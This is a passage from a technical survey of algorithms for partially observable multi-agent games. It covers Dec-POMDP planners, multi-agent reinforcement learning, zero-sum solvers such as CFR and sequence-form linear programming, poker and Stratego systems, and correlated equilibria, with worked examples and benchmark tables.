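where T is the horizon, ε is the smallest total probability of the observations kept at any step, and R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards. If the ignored observations have a total probability of 1% and the horizon is 100, this comes to 100 times the range of rewards, which no policy could exceed anyway. The bound also leaves out the loss from keeping only W trees. Seuken and Zilberstein say that its significance is mainly theoretical.

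How the planner chooses the trees matters as much as how many it keeps. Corona and Charpillet (2012) tested this on the 100-step tiger problem in *Distribution over Beliefs for Memory Bounded Dec-POMDP Planning*. The original method averaged a reward of 91.6 with seven trees, in about six seconds, and 138.4 with 20 trees, in nine minutes. Their method draws 100 sample beliefs and chooses a set of trees that does well over the whole sample, instead of one pair for each belief. It averaged 166.3 in under two seconds and usually kept only five trees. Those beliefs were sampled using the original method's simple policies. When the samples came from a policy that tracks beliefs from pooled observations, the same selection rule averaged only 91.2, and Corona and Charpillet say that their results depend strongly on which policy generates the samples.

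### Searching short windows

In 2024, Koops and colleagues adapted their version of multi-agent A* to find good policies quickly. The search considers only policies that depend on the last few observations, usually two or three, and merges sequences of recent observations when this loses nothing. It also limits the time spent on early steps by allowing L expansions for each step of the game. With L = 1,000 and a horizon of 100, it extends at most 100,000 partial policies. After 50,000 extensions, it discards partial policies that have not reached about the fiftieth step. Extending a policy always increases its measured progress by at least one, so the search never runs out of candidates before it finds a complete policy.

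An exact search needs an upper bound close to the true value, but a search for good policies only needs to rank good partial policies above bad ones. Koops and colleagues plan carefully for the next one to three steps and use a rough estimate for the rest. One estimate assumes the agents will see the state from then on, and another assumes they will earn the maximum reward at every step.

The choice of estimate can matter more than the length of the window. On the 100-step tiger problem, a window of three observations earned 170.9 with the maximum-reward estimate and careful planning for three steps. With the other estimate and careful planning for two steps, it earned 15.4, while a window of two earned 169.3. The longer window allows every policy that the shorter one does, so the search missed better policies. A team can also earn 170.9 by repeating the optimal three-step plan 32 times and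 then following the optimal four-step plan. Over 50 steps, the search found a policy worth 81.0, but 13 rounds of the three-step plan followed by the best eleven-step plan would earn 84.9. Koops and colleagues note that a window of four allows better 50-step policies, but also too many policies for their search to handle.

Box pushing suits short windows. One of the fast settings found a policy worth 2,431 over 100 steps in five seconds.

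### Policies for games with no fixed end

A policy tree for an endless game would be infinitely large. A finite-state controller is a fixed set of nodes with an action at each node and a rule that picks the next node from the latest observation. In the tiger problem, six nodes are enough to repeat the optimal three-step plan forever:

1. Listen. Go to node 2 after "left" and node 3 after "right".
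2. Listen. Go to node 4 after "left" and node 6 after "right".
3. Listen. Go to node 6 after "left" and node 5 after "right".
4. Open the right-hand door and return to node 1.
5. Open the left-hand door and return to node 1.
6. Listen and return to node 1.

Both agents return to node 1 after every third step, so they stay coordinated without communicating. With a discount factor of 0.9, one cycle is worth −2 − 1.8 + 0.81 × 9.19 = 3.64, and repeating it forever is worth 3.64 / (1 − 0.729) ≈ 13.4, compared with −20 for always listening.

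For an arbitrary pair of controllers, the planner solves one linear equation for each combination of a state and a node for each agent:

V(s, q₁, q₂) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′, o | s, a) V(s′, q₁′, q₂′),

where a is the joint action at nodes q₁ and q₂, and q₁′ and q₂′ are the nodes that follow joint observation o. Here that makes 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 equations. Finding good controllers is much harder, because each agent has (3 × 6²)⁶, or about 1.6 trillion, deterministic controllers with six nodes.

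In one method, Bernstein and colleagues improve a controller one node at a time. They use a linear program to look for new action and transition probabilities that raise the node's value in every state, whatever nodes the other agents are at. The controller stays the same size and never gets worse, but the condition is so strict that the search can stop at a poor controller. Other researchers use genetic algorithms, which mutate and combine controllers and keep the best. This approach does well on box pushing, as the results below show.

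Randomness can help agents with limited memory, although a team that remembers everything never needs it. Bernstein and colleagues give an example with two states that the agents cannot tell apart. The team earns R if both agents choose A in the first state or both choose B in the second, and loses R otherwise. If agents without memory toss separate coins, both choose the right action a quarter of the time, so the team loses R/2 per step on average. If they share a coin, both choose the right action half the time, and the team breaks even. The agents can receive the same list of random numbers beforehand, so they don't need to communicate. Larger controllers could achieve the same result without a shared coin, but Bernstein and colleagues leave open how much larger they must be.

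### When only the starting position is uncertain

In some problems, actions always work and sensors are always right, so the only uncertainty is about the initial state. For example, two robots may know a road network but not which roads are blocked. Yang You and colleagues call this a deterministic Dec-POMDP and solve it with alternating best responses.

If the other agents follow deterministic controllers, the best-response problem is deterministic too. The current state, the partners' nodes and the agent's own action together determine the next state, all observations and the partners' next nodes. After the start, observations can therefore only rule out possibilities, and specialised solvers take advantage of this. To get good starting policies, You and colleagues compute each agent's policy as if its partners could see the whole state.

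They tested the method on road networks where each of two robots earns 500 for reaching its goal, minus a penalty for the distance it travels. The largest network has more than ten million states. Their method found a joint policy worth 873 in about 28 minutes, up from 517 for the starting policies. An earlier version of alternating best response, which plans by random simulation, earned 531 in 69 minutes. No plan can earn more than 1,000, so 873 is at least 87% of the optimum. Multi-agent A* ran out of memory on the smallest network, which has about 2,600 states, even at a horizon of ten.

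Solving each best response more exactly can still give a slightly better result where it is feasible. On the smallest network, a general method that does this earned 918 to the new method's 913, but took 24 seconds instead of two. The new method does not apply to problems with noisy observations, such as the tiger problem.

### Results on three benchmarks

The table compares joint policies for the tiger problem, box pushing and the Mars rover problem. In the Mars rover problem, two rovers take samples at four sites, two of which need both rovers to drill at once. The occupancy-state method is the one by Dibangoye and colleagues from the previous section. A dash means the sources give no value.

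| Method | Tiger, 10 steps | Tiger, 100 steps | Box, 10 steps | Box, 100 steps | Mars, 10 steps | Mars, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-bounded, 20 trees | – | 138.4 | – | – | – | – |
| Memory-bounded, improved | – | – | 189.3 | 2,112.1 | – | – |
| Memory-bounded, Corona and Charpillet | – | 166.3 | – | – | – | – |
| Genetic search over controllers | 13.57 | 169.3 | 217.0 | 2,420.3 | – | – |
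| Occupancy states | 15.18 | 170.9 | 223.7 | – | 26.31 | 249.9 |
| Short windows, Koops and colleagues | 15.18 | 170.9 | 224.3 | 2,433.5 | 26.31 | 234.1 |
| Two memory states, Sinha and colleagues | 13.76 | 120.3 | 223.8 | 2,352.2 | 26.32 | 252.6 |
| Best upper bound | 15.18 | 206.4 | 224.5 | 2,453.4 | 26.32 | 265.7 |

No method is best on all three problems. On the 100-step tiger problem, policies that use longer histories earn about 171, compared with 120 for two memory states and 152 for four. On the Mars problem, the fixed-memory method does best, probably because remembering more helps little there and makes the search harder. Koops and colleagues raised their own result to 244.0 by also merging unlikely windows, which loses some accuracy.

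These values come from runs on different computers with different time limits. The memory-bounded tiger results are averages over 50 runs, while Sinha and colleagues report the best of five starts. Seuken and Zilberstein call their box-pushing values preliminary. For the Mars problem, one table from Sinha and colleagues lists 252.6 with two memory states, while another lists 252.6 with one state and 252.0 with two.

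### Learning without a model

All the methods above need the model or at least a simulator built from it, and many also need tables small enough to list. If the model is unknown or its states are images, a team can learn from sampled play instead. The usual approach is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in simulation, the learning program can use any information, including the true state and all agents' observations, but each finished policy uses only its own agent's observations. The policies are usually recurrent neural networks, which carry memory from one step to the next.

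One way to use the extra information is to train a central critic, a network that estimates the team's future reward from all the available information. The program makes an action more likely if it led to a better result than the critic predicted. MAPPO, a widely used algorithm from 2021, works this way. The agents need the critic only during training.

Value factorisation instead learns the value of each joint action as a combination of one value per agent. Value-decomposition networks, from 2017, add them up:

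Q(a₁, …, aₙ) = Q₁(a₁) + … + Qₙ(aₙ),

where each Qᵢ also depends on agent i's own history. After each sampled step, the program compares Q with the reward plus the discounted best Q at the next step, and adjusts the networks to reduce the difference. Each agent can then choose the action with its own highest value, and the choices together maximise the sum. For ten agents with five actions each, this takes 50 comparisons instead of 9.8 million. QMIX, from 2018, replaces the sum with any function that never falls when one agent's value rises. Its combination can depend on the true state during training, and each agent can still choose alone.

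Neither form can represent the two-by-two game above. Agent 1 should play a when agent 2 plays a, and b when agent 2 plays b, so Q₁(a) would have to be both higher and lower than Q₁(b). The networks can only learn an approximation, which depends on the actions they have seen. If all four joint actions are equally common in training, the closest sum gives −1 to both playing b, −5 to both playing a and −3 to the other two. The team chooses b and earns 6, although the estimate is far off. If each agent independently plays a 90% of the time, the closest sum gives 1.7 to both playing a and −16.7 to both playing b. The team then chooses a and earns 2, as it did with alternating best response. Later methods allow more general combinations that can represent this game, but the agents still have to try b together often enough for the networks to learn its value.

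You and colleagues compared their planner with MAPPO and with independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns on its own and treats its partners as part of the environment. MAPPO earned 809 to the planner's 913 on the smallest road network, and 253 to the planner's 873 on the largest. MAPPO usually completed the tasks but took longer routes, and independent Q-learning beat it on most problems despite having no central critic. The planner had the exact model, while the learners had 10,000 episodes of at most 100 steps each, which is little training for neural networks. The comparison did not include value factorisation.

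The guarantees for learning are weaker than for planning. If a factorised form can represent the true values exactly, each agent's best action is part of a best joint action, but a neural network is not guaranteed to learn those values. The result by Yang and Doan described earlier guarantees only an approximate equilibrium, and the two-by-two game also has an equilibrium in which both agents play action *a*.

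## Solving two-player zero-sum games

All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value, so a player can't get stuck in a poor one, as a team can in the two-by-two game of the last section. A player that takes its policy from any equilibrium earns at least that value on average, whatever the opponent does. However, a good policy usually has to be random, unlike a team's best policy. An example is the second agent's choice of door in the one-step zero-sum tiger game.

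There are two main ways to compute such a policy. One is to unroll the game into a tree and solve the tree, which is the simplest choice if the tree fits in memory. The other is to plan over beliefs without building the tree, which suits longer games with few hidden states and works best when one player sees everything. For the largest games, programs search only from the current position or learn a policy by playing against themselves.

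### One variable per sequence of moves

In Kuhn poker, two players each put one chip in the pot and get one of three cards: a jack, a queen or a king. Player 1 either checks or bets another chip. After a bet, player 2 either folds or calls by adding a chip. After a check, player 2 either checks or bets, and if player 2 bets, player 1 folds or calls. The higher card wins unless somebody folds.

Each player has six information sets with two actions each, so each has 2⁶ = 64 deterministic policies. A planner could list the payoffs for all 4,096 policy pairs and solve the resulting matrix game. This is infeasible for larger games because the matrix can be doubly exponentially larger than the POSG, as Zhang and Sandholm (2024) point out in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*.

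The *sequence form* avoids listing policies. It has one variable for each sequence of a player's own moves, such as "holding the king, check and then call". The variable is the product of the probabilities with which the player makes those moves, leaving out chance and the opponent. Player 1 has four sequences per card (bet, check, check then fold, and check then call), plus an empty sequence whose value is 1, for 13 in all. Player 2 also has 13. For the king, player 1's variables must satisfy

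x(bet) + x(check) = 1

x(check, fold) + x(check, call) = x(check).

If x(check) = 0.6 and x(check, call) = 0.45, player 1 checks 60% of the time and calls a later bet with probability 0.45/0.6 = 0.75.

These products make the expected payoff linear in each player's variables. It equals xᵀAy, where y holds player 2's variables, and each entry of A adds up the payoffs of the endings that one pair of sequences can produce, multiplied by the probability of the cards. In Kuhn poker, only 30 of the 169 entries are non-zero, one for each of five ways to play six deals. An equilibrium solves

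max over x, min over y of xᵀAy.

Schwarz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Computation in Extensive-Form Games with Stochastic Action Sets*, note that the valid plans form a convex polytope, known as a treeplex. Linear programming can therefore find the equilibrium. Kovařík and colleagues write the program for player 2 as

minimise eᵀu subject to Fy = f, Eᵀu − Ay ≥ 0, y ≥ 0.

The equations Fy = f are player 2's version of the constraints above, and E and e describe player 1's. The vector u has one entry for each of player 1's information sets, plus one for the start of the game. Each entry is the most player 1 can earn from that point on, weighted by the probability that the cards and player 2's moves lead there. For example, u(king) must be at least what player 1 earns by betting a king. It must also be at least what player 1 earns by checking when player 2 checks too, plus u(king,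 facing a bet). For Kuhn poker, the program has 20 variables, seven equations and 13 inequalities.

In the solution, player 2 always bets or calls with the king. With the queen, it checks when it can and calls a bet one time in three. With the jack, it folds to a bet and bluffs one time in three after a check. Player 1 can then earn at most:

| Player 1's card | Betting | Checking, then replying as well as possible | Best |
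|---|---|---|---|
| King | 7/18 | 7/18 | 7/18 |
| Queen | −3/18 | −2/18 | −2/18 |
| Jack | −6/18 | −6/18 | −6/18 |

These figures already include the one-third chance of each card, so they add up to the value of the game, −1/18. Player 2 wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

However, the tree grows exponentially with the horizon. In the zero-sum tiger game, each agent has 130 sequences over three steps, compared with 2,187 distinct deterministic behaviours. Over ten steps, each agent has about 36 million sequences, and the tree has 5.6 × 10¹⁷ leaves.

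### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, needs no payoff matrix. The program plays the whole game against itself in rounds. After each round, it calculates each action's regret, which is how much more that action would have earned than the policy it used, and shifts probability towards the actions with positive regret.

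The "counterfactual" part is a weight. If q(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a at information set s, and v(s) is the expected reward under the current policy, the program multiplies both by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead to s if the player itself tried to get there. If the player's own probabilities counted as well, a player who never checked a king would never learn what to do after checking one. The total regret for an action is

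R(s, a) = Σ P₋ᵢ(s) × [q(s, a) − v(s)],

summed over the rounds so far, where P₋ᵢ(s) is the weight. In the next round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its total regret, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, it chooses uniformly.

In round 1, everyone plays uniformly at random. If player 1 has a jack, betting at its first decision earns −0.5 on average, because player 2 folds half the time and otherwise wins two chips. Checking earns −1.25, so the current policy earns the average of the two, −0.875. Each action's regret is its gain over the current policy, weighted by the 1/3 probability of getting a jack. Betting gets a regret of 0.375/3 = 0.125 and checking gets −0.125, so player 1 always bets its jack in round 2.

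The other decisions change at the same time. Player 2 now calls every bet with a queen or a king and bets after every check, and player 1 folds a jack when it faces a bet. In round 2, betting the jack therefore loses two chips, and checking it loses one:

| | Bet | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Value in round 1 | −0.5 | −1.25 |
| Regret from round 1 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| Value in round 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Regret from round 2 | 0 | 0.333 |
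| Total | 0.125 | 0.208 |
| Probability in round 3 | 0.375 | 0.625 |

The policies can keep swinging, but their average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium, in which player 1 bets a jack at most a third of the time. The bound on the error after T rounds is proportional to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. A popular variant, CFR+, resets negative totals to zero after every round, so an action that did badly early can recover quickly. With that change alone, the totals in the example would be 0.125 and 0.333, and player 1 would bet 27% of the time in round 3.

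CFR stores only a few numbers for each action at each information set, so it can handle far larger trees than linear programming can. In 2015, Bowling and colleagues used CFR+ to solve two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has more than 10¹⁴ information sets, almost exactly.

### Starting from a few policies

The *double oracle* algorithm is meant to avoid covering the whole game. It starts with one policy per player and solves the small matrix game between the current policies. It then adds each player's best response to the other's solution and repeats until neither best response improves that player's payoff. Finding each best response means solving a POMDP, which can be hard, but a few dozen or a few hundred rounds are often enough. Zhang and Sandholm note that versions with learned best responses have produced strong play in StarCraft and in a small form of Stratego.

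They also prove that the number of rounds can be exponential. In one of their games, two players each choose a number between 0 and 2ᵏ − 1, one binary digit at a time, without seeing the other's digits. The player with the higher number wins one point, or two if it is higher by exactly one. Both players should choose the highest number. But if the largest number in the current policies is M, the best response is never above M + 1, so the largest number rises by at most one per round. With k = 20, the algorithm takes hundreds of thousands of rounds from a typical random start, even though the POSG has only a few dozen states.

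### When one player sees everything

The belief route is easiest in one-sided games, where player 1 has partial information, and player 2 sees the state and everything player 1 sees. Player 2 then knows what player 1 believes, so neither has to reason about beliefs about beliefs. The value depends only on player 1's belief b about the state:

V(b) = min over π₂, max over π₁ of (E[R] + γ Σ Pr(a₁, o) V(b′)).

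Here π₁ and π₂ are the players' rules for the current step, and b′ is player 1's belief after it takes action a₁ and sees o. The update to b′ accounts for the fact that player 2's actions can depend on the state and so reveal information about it. *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016) gave the first algorithm of this kind for discounted pursuit games with no fixed end. Its value functions depend on the pursuers' positions and their belief about the evader's position, not on the history of moves.

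Suppose the second agent in the one-step zero-sum tiger game can see the tiger. If the first agent thinks both doors equally likely, the second always opens the tiger's door. The first can do no better than open a door at random, for an average of (−50 − 100)/2 = −75, compared with −46 when neither sees the tiger. If the first agent knows that the tiger is on the left, the value is −65.9. The first agent then opens the left door 68% of the time and the right door otherwise, because if the second always opened the tiger's door, the first would do better to open that door too.

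Heuristic search value iteration can use these two results to bound the value of other beliefs, as it does for teams. Suppose the tiger is on the left with probability 0.75. The 68% policy guarantees −65.9 if the tiger is on the left and −84.1 if it is on the right, so the value is at least 0.75 × (−65.9) + 0.25 × (−84.1) ≈ −70.5. The value is convex in the belief, and 0.75 is halfway between the two solved cases, so the value is at most the average of their values, also −70.5. The bounds are equal, so the planner does not have to solve this case.

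In longer games, the search also works much as it does for teams, except that at each step the planner solves a linear program to find both players' rules, then moves to the action and observation that lead to the largest remaining gap between the bounds. The number of histories no longer matters, but a belief still needs one number per state.

### Compressing the belief

*Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2019) reduces that number in a computer-security game. An attacker controls one machine in a network and wants to reach a target at the lowest cost. At each stage, the attacker picks a path to the target, and the defender places a honeypot on one connection. The honeypot is a decoy that detects the attacker and raises the cost of using that connection. An attacker who hits it can choose a new path from any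 machine already infected. The defender learns only whether the attacker hit the honeypot.

The state is the set of infected machines. The first machine is always infected and the game ends when the last is infected, so n machines give 2ⁿ⁻² + 1 states, or 32,769 for 17 machines. Horák and colleagues replace the belief over these sets with the probability that each machine is infected, which takes only 17 numbers.

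Keeping only each machine's infection probability loses information about which infections occur together. If two machines are each infected with probability 0.5, exactly one may always be infected, or both may be infected half the time and neither otherwise. The attacker always has a foothold in the first case but only half the time in the second. The method lets the attacker choose the worst full belief for the defender that matches the probabilities, so the resulting value never overestimates how well the defender can do. The value remains convex, so the planner can still use bounds in the same way.

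Horák and colleagues compared this method with the original one on random networks. The original was competitive on small networks but ran out of memory on half of the 11-machine networks, which have only 513 states. The compressed version used less than one gigabyte even on the hardest 17-machine networks and was orders of magnitude faster. On networks with five to ten machines, all of which the original could solve, the compression lost at most about 1% of the value. The loss on the largest networks is unknown because they have no exact solutions. The small loss may also depend on this game, in which infecting another machine never makes the attacker worse off.

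### Why a public belief does not give a safe strategy

When both players have private information, a planner has to work with a public belief or an occupancy state. Either can give the right value and still lead to a bad policy. In matching pennies, one player hides a coin with heads or tails up, and the other guesses which, winning one point if correct and losing one if wrong.

Before the guess, the value depends on the probability p that the hider chose heads. *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2023) uses a cooperative version of the game to show that ordinary backward planning fails here, because it evaluates the guess before p is known. Once p is part of the state, the guesser's value is |2p − 1|, and the hider's best choice is p = 0.5, which gives the correct game value of 0.

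At p = 0.5, however, guessing heads every time earns 0, as does every other way of guessing, so a planner that returns "always heads" has evaluated the belief correctly. But a real hider can notice the habit, always choose tails, and win every time, so the policy has an exploitability of 1. A sensible hider would play p = 0.5, but the actual opponent need not. Teams avoid this problem because the partner follows the plan.

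One remedy is to compute a separate value for each piece of private information the opponent might have. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) defines the value of a subgame in this way. In rock-paper-scissors, after the first player has secretly chosen, the first player has three values, one per choice, and the second player has one. In matching pennies, always guessing heads gives the hider −1 if the coin shows heads and 1 if it shows tails, while guessing heads or tails with equal probability gives the hider 0 in both cases. A planner that keeps both of the hider's values at or below 0 must therefore guess with equal probability.

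Another remedy is to assume that both players announce their policies and to add a small bonus for randomness. At p = 0.5, guessing at random is then the only best choice. But real opponents do not announce their policies, and according to *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs*, the resulting strategies can still be highly exploitable in the original game. Gradually removing the bonus helps in experiments but has no guarantee.

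Occupancy states have the same problem, because a planner that chooses rules for both players at a known occupancy state has assumed what the opponent did earlier. *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* deals with this by recording the policies behind its bounds. Its algorithm was the first heuristic search value iteration method for the general two-sided case proven to get within any chosen error in finite time. However, its linear programs can be exponentially large in the horizon, and its bounds rely on nearby occupancy states having similar values. Cunha and colleagues note that these bounds can generalise poorly from one occupancy state to another.

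### A game with separate states

In November 2025, Escudie and colleagues published *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs*, which presents a reduction that preserves the value, the equilibria and each player's information. The reduction gives each player its own local state, called an *occupancy set*, which contains every occupancy state consistent with that player's past rules, whatever the opponent did. A player's choices change only its own set, so the reduced game has independent transitions. The two sets share exactly one occupancy state, the one that the two players' rules together produce.

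In matching pennies, the guesser's set contains every probability p of heads from 0 to 1. The planner judges a guessing rule by its worst result over the set. Always guessing heads is worth −1 because the set contains p = 0. Guessing at random is worth 0 at every p.

Whole sets are too large to compute with, so the algorithm stores a collection of plans for one player, along with each plan's payoff against every possible reply. For the guesser, it might store "heads", which has a payoff of 1 if the coin shows heads and −1 if it shows tails, and "tails", which has the reverse. One step earlier, before the hider has chosen, a linear program finds the mixture of stored plans with the best guaranteed expected payoff. Playing "heads" and "tails" with probability 1/2 each guarantees an expected payoff of 0.

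The algorithm is a form of point-based value iteration, which improves the value function only at a sample of beliefs. Here, each belief is a distribution over the state and one player's history, given what the other player has seen. The algorithm adds a belief to the sample only if it is far from those already there. For stages 0 to ℓ, the exploitability of the resulting policy is at most

ε ≤ [4mδ/(1 − γ)²] × [1 + (ℓ + 1)γ^(ℓ+2) − (ℓ + 2)γ^(ℓ+1)],

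where m is the largest size of a single reward, and δ is the largest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest one in the sample. The distance is the sum of the differences in probability, so it is at most 2. As γ approaches 1, the bound becomes 2mδ(ℓ + 1)(ℓ + 2). For seven steps and rewards between −1 and 1, this is 112δ. To guarantee an exploitability of 0.1, every reachable belief would have to be within about 0.0009 of a sampled one, which is impractical for all but tiny games. The bound proves that the method converges, but the evidence for any particular policy has to come from measuring its exploitability.

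### Results of the reduction

The 2025 experiments compared three versions of the algorithm with CFR+ and with HSVI, the earlier value iteration method described above. Each run had two hours. Two of the versions prune, discarding stored plans and beliefs that seem unnecessary. The table shows the exploitability of the policies produced by the version without pruning and by the more reliable of the two that prune. The pursuit–evasion games are played on small grids, where each player sees the other only in adjacent cells and the evader can lose up to 100 in a single step.

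| Game | Steps | No pruning | Pruning | Earlier value iteration | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Tiger | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Out of time | 0.01 |
| Adversarial Tiger | 7 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Out of time | Out of memory |
| Competitive Tiger | 7 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Out of time | Out of memory |
| Recycling robots | 7 | 0.07 | 0.02 | Out of time | Out of memory |
| Matching pennies | 7 | 0.05 | 0.04 | Out of time | 0.06 |
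| Pursuit–evasion, 3 × 3 × 2 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.00 | Out of time | 0.10 |
| Pursuit–evasion, 2 × 2 | 4 | 37.00 | 1.00 | Out of time | Out of memory |
| Pursuit–evasion, 3 × 3 × 2 | 4 | 95.00 | 6.00 | Out of time | Out of memory |

On Adversarial Tiger with seven steps, the new method reaches an exploitability of 0.00, while CFR+ runs out of memory. CFR+ stores numbers for every history, and it already fails at four steps in Competitive Tiger, where each player has twelve combinations of action and observation per step. CFR+ remains competitive on matching pennies, which has few histories. Over four steps, CFR+, the earlier value iteration and the best new version all reach 0.01.

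The method can be unreliable on pursuit–evasion games. In the three-step game in the table, the true value is 0, but the version without pruning gives −22 and the other pruning version gives −41. In the four-step game on the same grid, the version without pruning is exploitable by 95. Pruning reduces this to 6, but combining the two kinds of pruning loses the formal guarantee.

The method also returned policies for most games at ten steps. The values look plausible, but computing exploitability exceeded the time allowed, so the safety of those policies was not measured.

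Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs*, trace most of the running time to a single large linear program at each update, which grows as the algorithm stores more plans. They let the planner fix player 1's rule first and player 2's rule afterwards, as Peralez and colleagues do for teams. Once player 1's rule is fixed, the planner can find player 2's best reply for each private history separately and reuse the results. This replaces the large program with two smaller ones, and they report much lower exploitability than the 2025 version, the earlier value iteration and CFR+. The work per update is polynomial in the number of histories, which still grows exponentially with the horizon.

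*Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026) presents an algorithm that stores one policy per player instead of a value function for the whole game. It computes what each policy would earn against an opponent that plays a best response. It improves the policies only in situations that arise when they play each other, mixes each improvement into the old policy gradually, and adds some random exploration. At short horizons it is competitive with point-based value iteration, the earlier search and CFR+, and at longer ones it often reaches a given exploitability faster. The convergence proof assumes that exploration covers enough of the game and that each local update is exact.

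### Search in very large games

Full-size poker is too large for a program to store the game tree or a solved value for every belief. But the program can store the public belief at the current position, because a player in Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible hands. Two lists of 1,326 probabilities, one per player, describe what an onlooker believes about the players' cards.

Kovařík and colleagues describe CFR-D, a version of CFR that uses this to save memory. It stores only the early part of the game, called the trunk. In Kuhn poker, the trunk could be player 1's first move, with one subgame after a check and another after a bet. In each iteration, CFR-D works out the probabilities of the players' private cards at the end of the trunk and solves each subgame separately. It then keeps one value per private hand and discards the rest of the solution. CFR-D is slower than CFR, and the program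 has to solve a subgame again when play reaches it.

Recomputing a policy during play is safe only if the new policy keeps the opponent from earning more than the values already computed for them, as in matching pennies. DeepStack, a 2017 program for two-player no-limit hold'em, kept the probabilities of its own hands and one such value for each hand the opponent might hold. At each decision, it computed a new policy that enforced this limit, looking only a few moves ahead and using a neural network to estimate the values beyond that. Eleven professionals each completed 3,000 hands against it, and it beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. Also in 2017, Libratus beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands. It stored a strategy for a simplified version of the whole game and refined it during play.

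The network's input has to include the probabilities of both players' hands because, as Garrido-Merchán explains, a position described only by its public moves has no well-defined value. *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) proves that the probabilities of all the histories in a public state are enough to define the value, and that in general the public state can't be split into smaller pieces. ReBeL (2020) and Student of Games (2023) train such networks through self-play and search with them much as chess and Go programs do.

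This stops working when there is too much private information. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of about 1.4 × 10³³ distinct ways, too many for any program to list their probabilities. DeepNash, the system in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), therefore uses a neural network to choose each move directly from what the player has seen, without storing explicit beliefs or searching. During training, DeepNash plays against itself with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which keeps the policy from cycling. When the policy settles, it becomes the new reference, and training continues. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that DeepNash ranked third among expert players on the online platform Gravon and won nearly every match against existing programs.

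Ataraxos, a system from late 2025, adds search to self-play. It uses a network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces instead of keeping a full list of probabilities. It decisively beat one of the strongest human players after training that cost only a few thousand dollars.

In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can reach, so almost nothing is public. A search starting from every position consistent with common knowledge would be enormous. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, present Obscuro, a program that searches without working out what is common knowledge. It was significantly stronger than the best earlier program and than human players, including the best in the world. They describe Fog of War chess as the largest zero-sum game in which this kind of search has succeeded.

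Some large games may not need search or specialised learning rules. In Generals.io, two players with limited vision expand their territory and try to capture each other's general. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network on wins and losses alone, using an ordinary policy-gradient method, for seven days on four graphics processors. A running average of the network's parameters, a little like the average policy in CFR, played better than the latest version. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18 and came first in all ten weekly rankings while it was on the public ladder. These scores show that it is stronger than the people it played, but not how much an opponent trained specifically to beat it could win.

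## Computing equilibria when interests are mixed or teams compete

When the players' interests partly agree, or a third player joins, equilibria no longer all have the same value. Players may prefer different equilibria, and if each plays its strategy from a different equilibrium, the result can be bad for everyone. The designer therefore has to decide what kind of equilibrium to look for and, if there are several, which one to use.

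### Three kinds of equilibrium

Suppose the two agents in the tiger problem now keep their own rewards and have just reached the treasure together. Each can share it or try to grab all of it, without seeing what the other does. Agent 1's reward comes first in each cell:

| | Agent 2 shares | Agent 2 grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 shares | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Agent 1 grabs | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

This game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one agent grabs and the other shares. In the third, each agent shares with probability 2/3. Sharing then earns 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 4.67 and grabbing earns 2/3 × 7 = 4.67, so neither agent gains by changing. If each agent plays its part of its preferred equilibrium, both grab and get nothing.

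A *correlated equilibrium* adds a trusted device that draws a joint action at random and tells each agent only its own part. Suppose the device is equally likely to draw "both share", "only agent 1 grabs" and "only agent 2 grabs". An agent that hears "share" knows that the other heard "share" with probability 1/2, so sharing earns 4 and grabbing earns 3.5. An agent that hears "grab" knows that the other heard "share", so grabbing earns 7 and sharing earns 6. Both agents do best by obeying, and each earns 5 on average. In general, a distribution over joint actions is a correlated equilibrium if

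E[Rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ E[Rᵢ(φ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ)]

for every agent i and every rule φ that replaces recommended actions with others. Here aᵢ is the recommendation to agent i, and a₋ᵢ stands for the recommendations to everyone else.

In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, an agent must decide whether to obey before it hears the recommendation, so φ must replace every recommendation with the same action. The two definitions coincide when agents have only two actions, but they differ in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the device draws uniformly from the six outcomes in which somebody wins. A player who commits to any one action before hearing the recommendation faces rock, paper and scissors equally often and averages 0, the same as by obeying. But a player who is told to play rock knows that the opponent has paper or scissors, and does better by switching to scissors, which wins half the time and otherwise ties.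 The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium.

*Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) defines all three for POSGs, where φ can also depend on everything the agent has seen. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one. In a game with several steps, the device can announce actions one at a time or give each agent its whole plan at the start. An agent that knows its whole plan can use that information to find profitable deviations, so fewer distributions qualify as equilibria. *Value-Set Iteration* (Gan and Majumdar, 2025) uses the step-by-step version because in practice agents usually receive information between decisions.

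### Why a Nash equilibrium is hard to find

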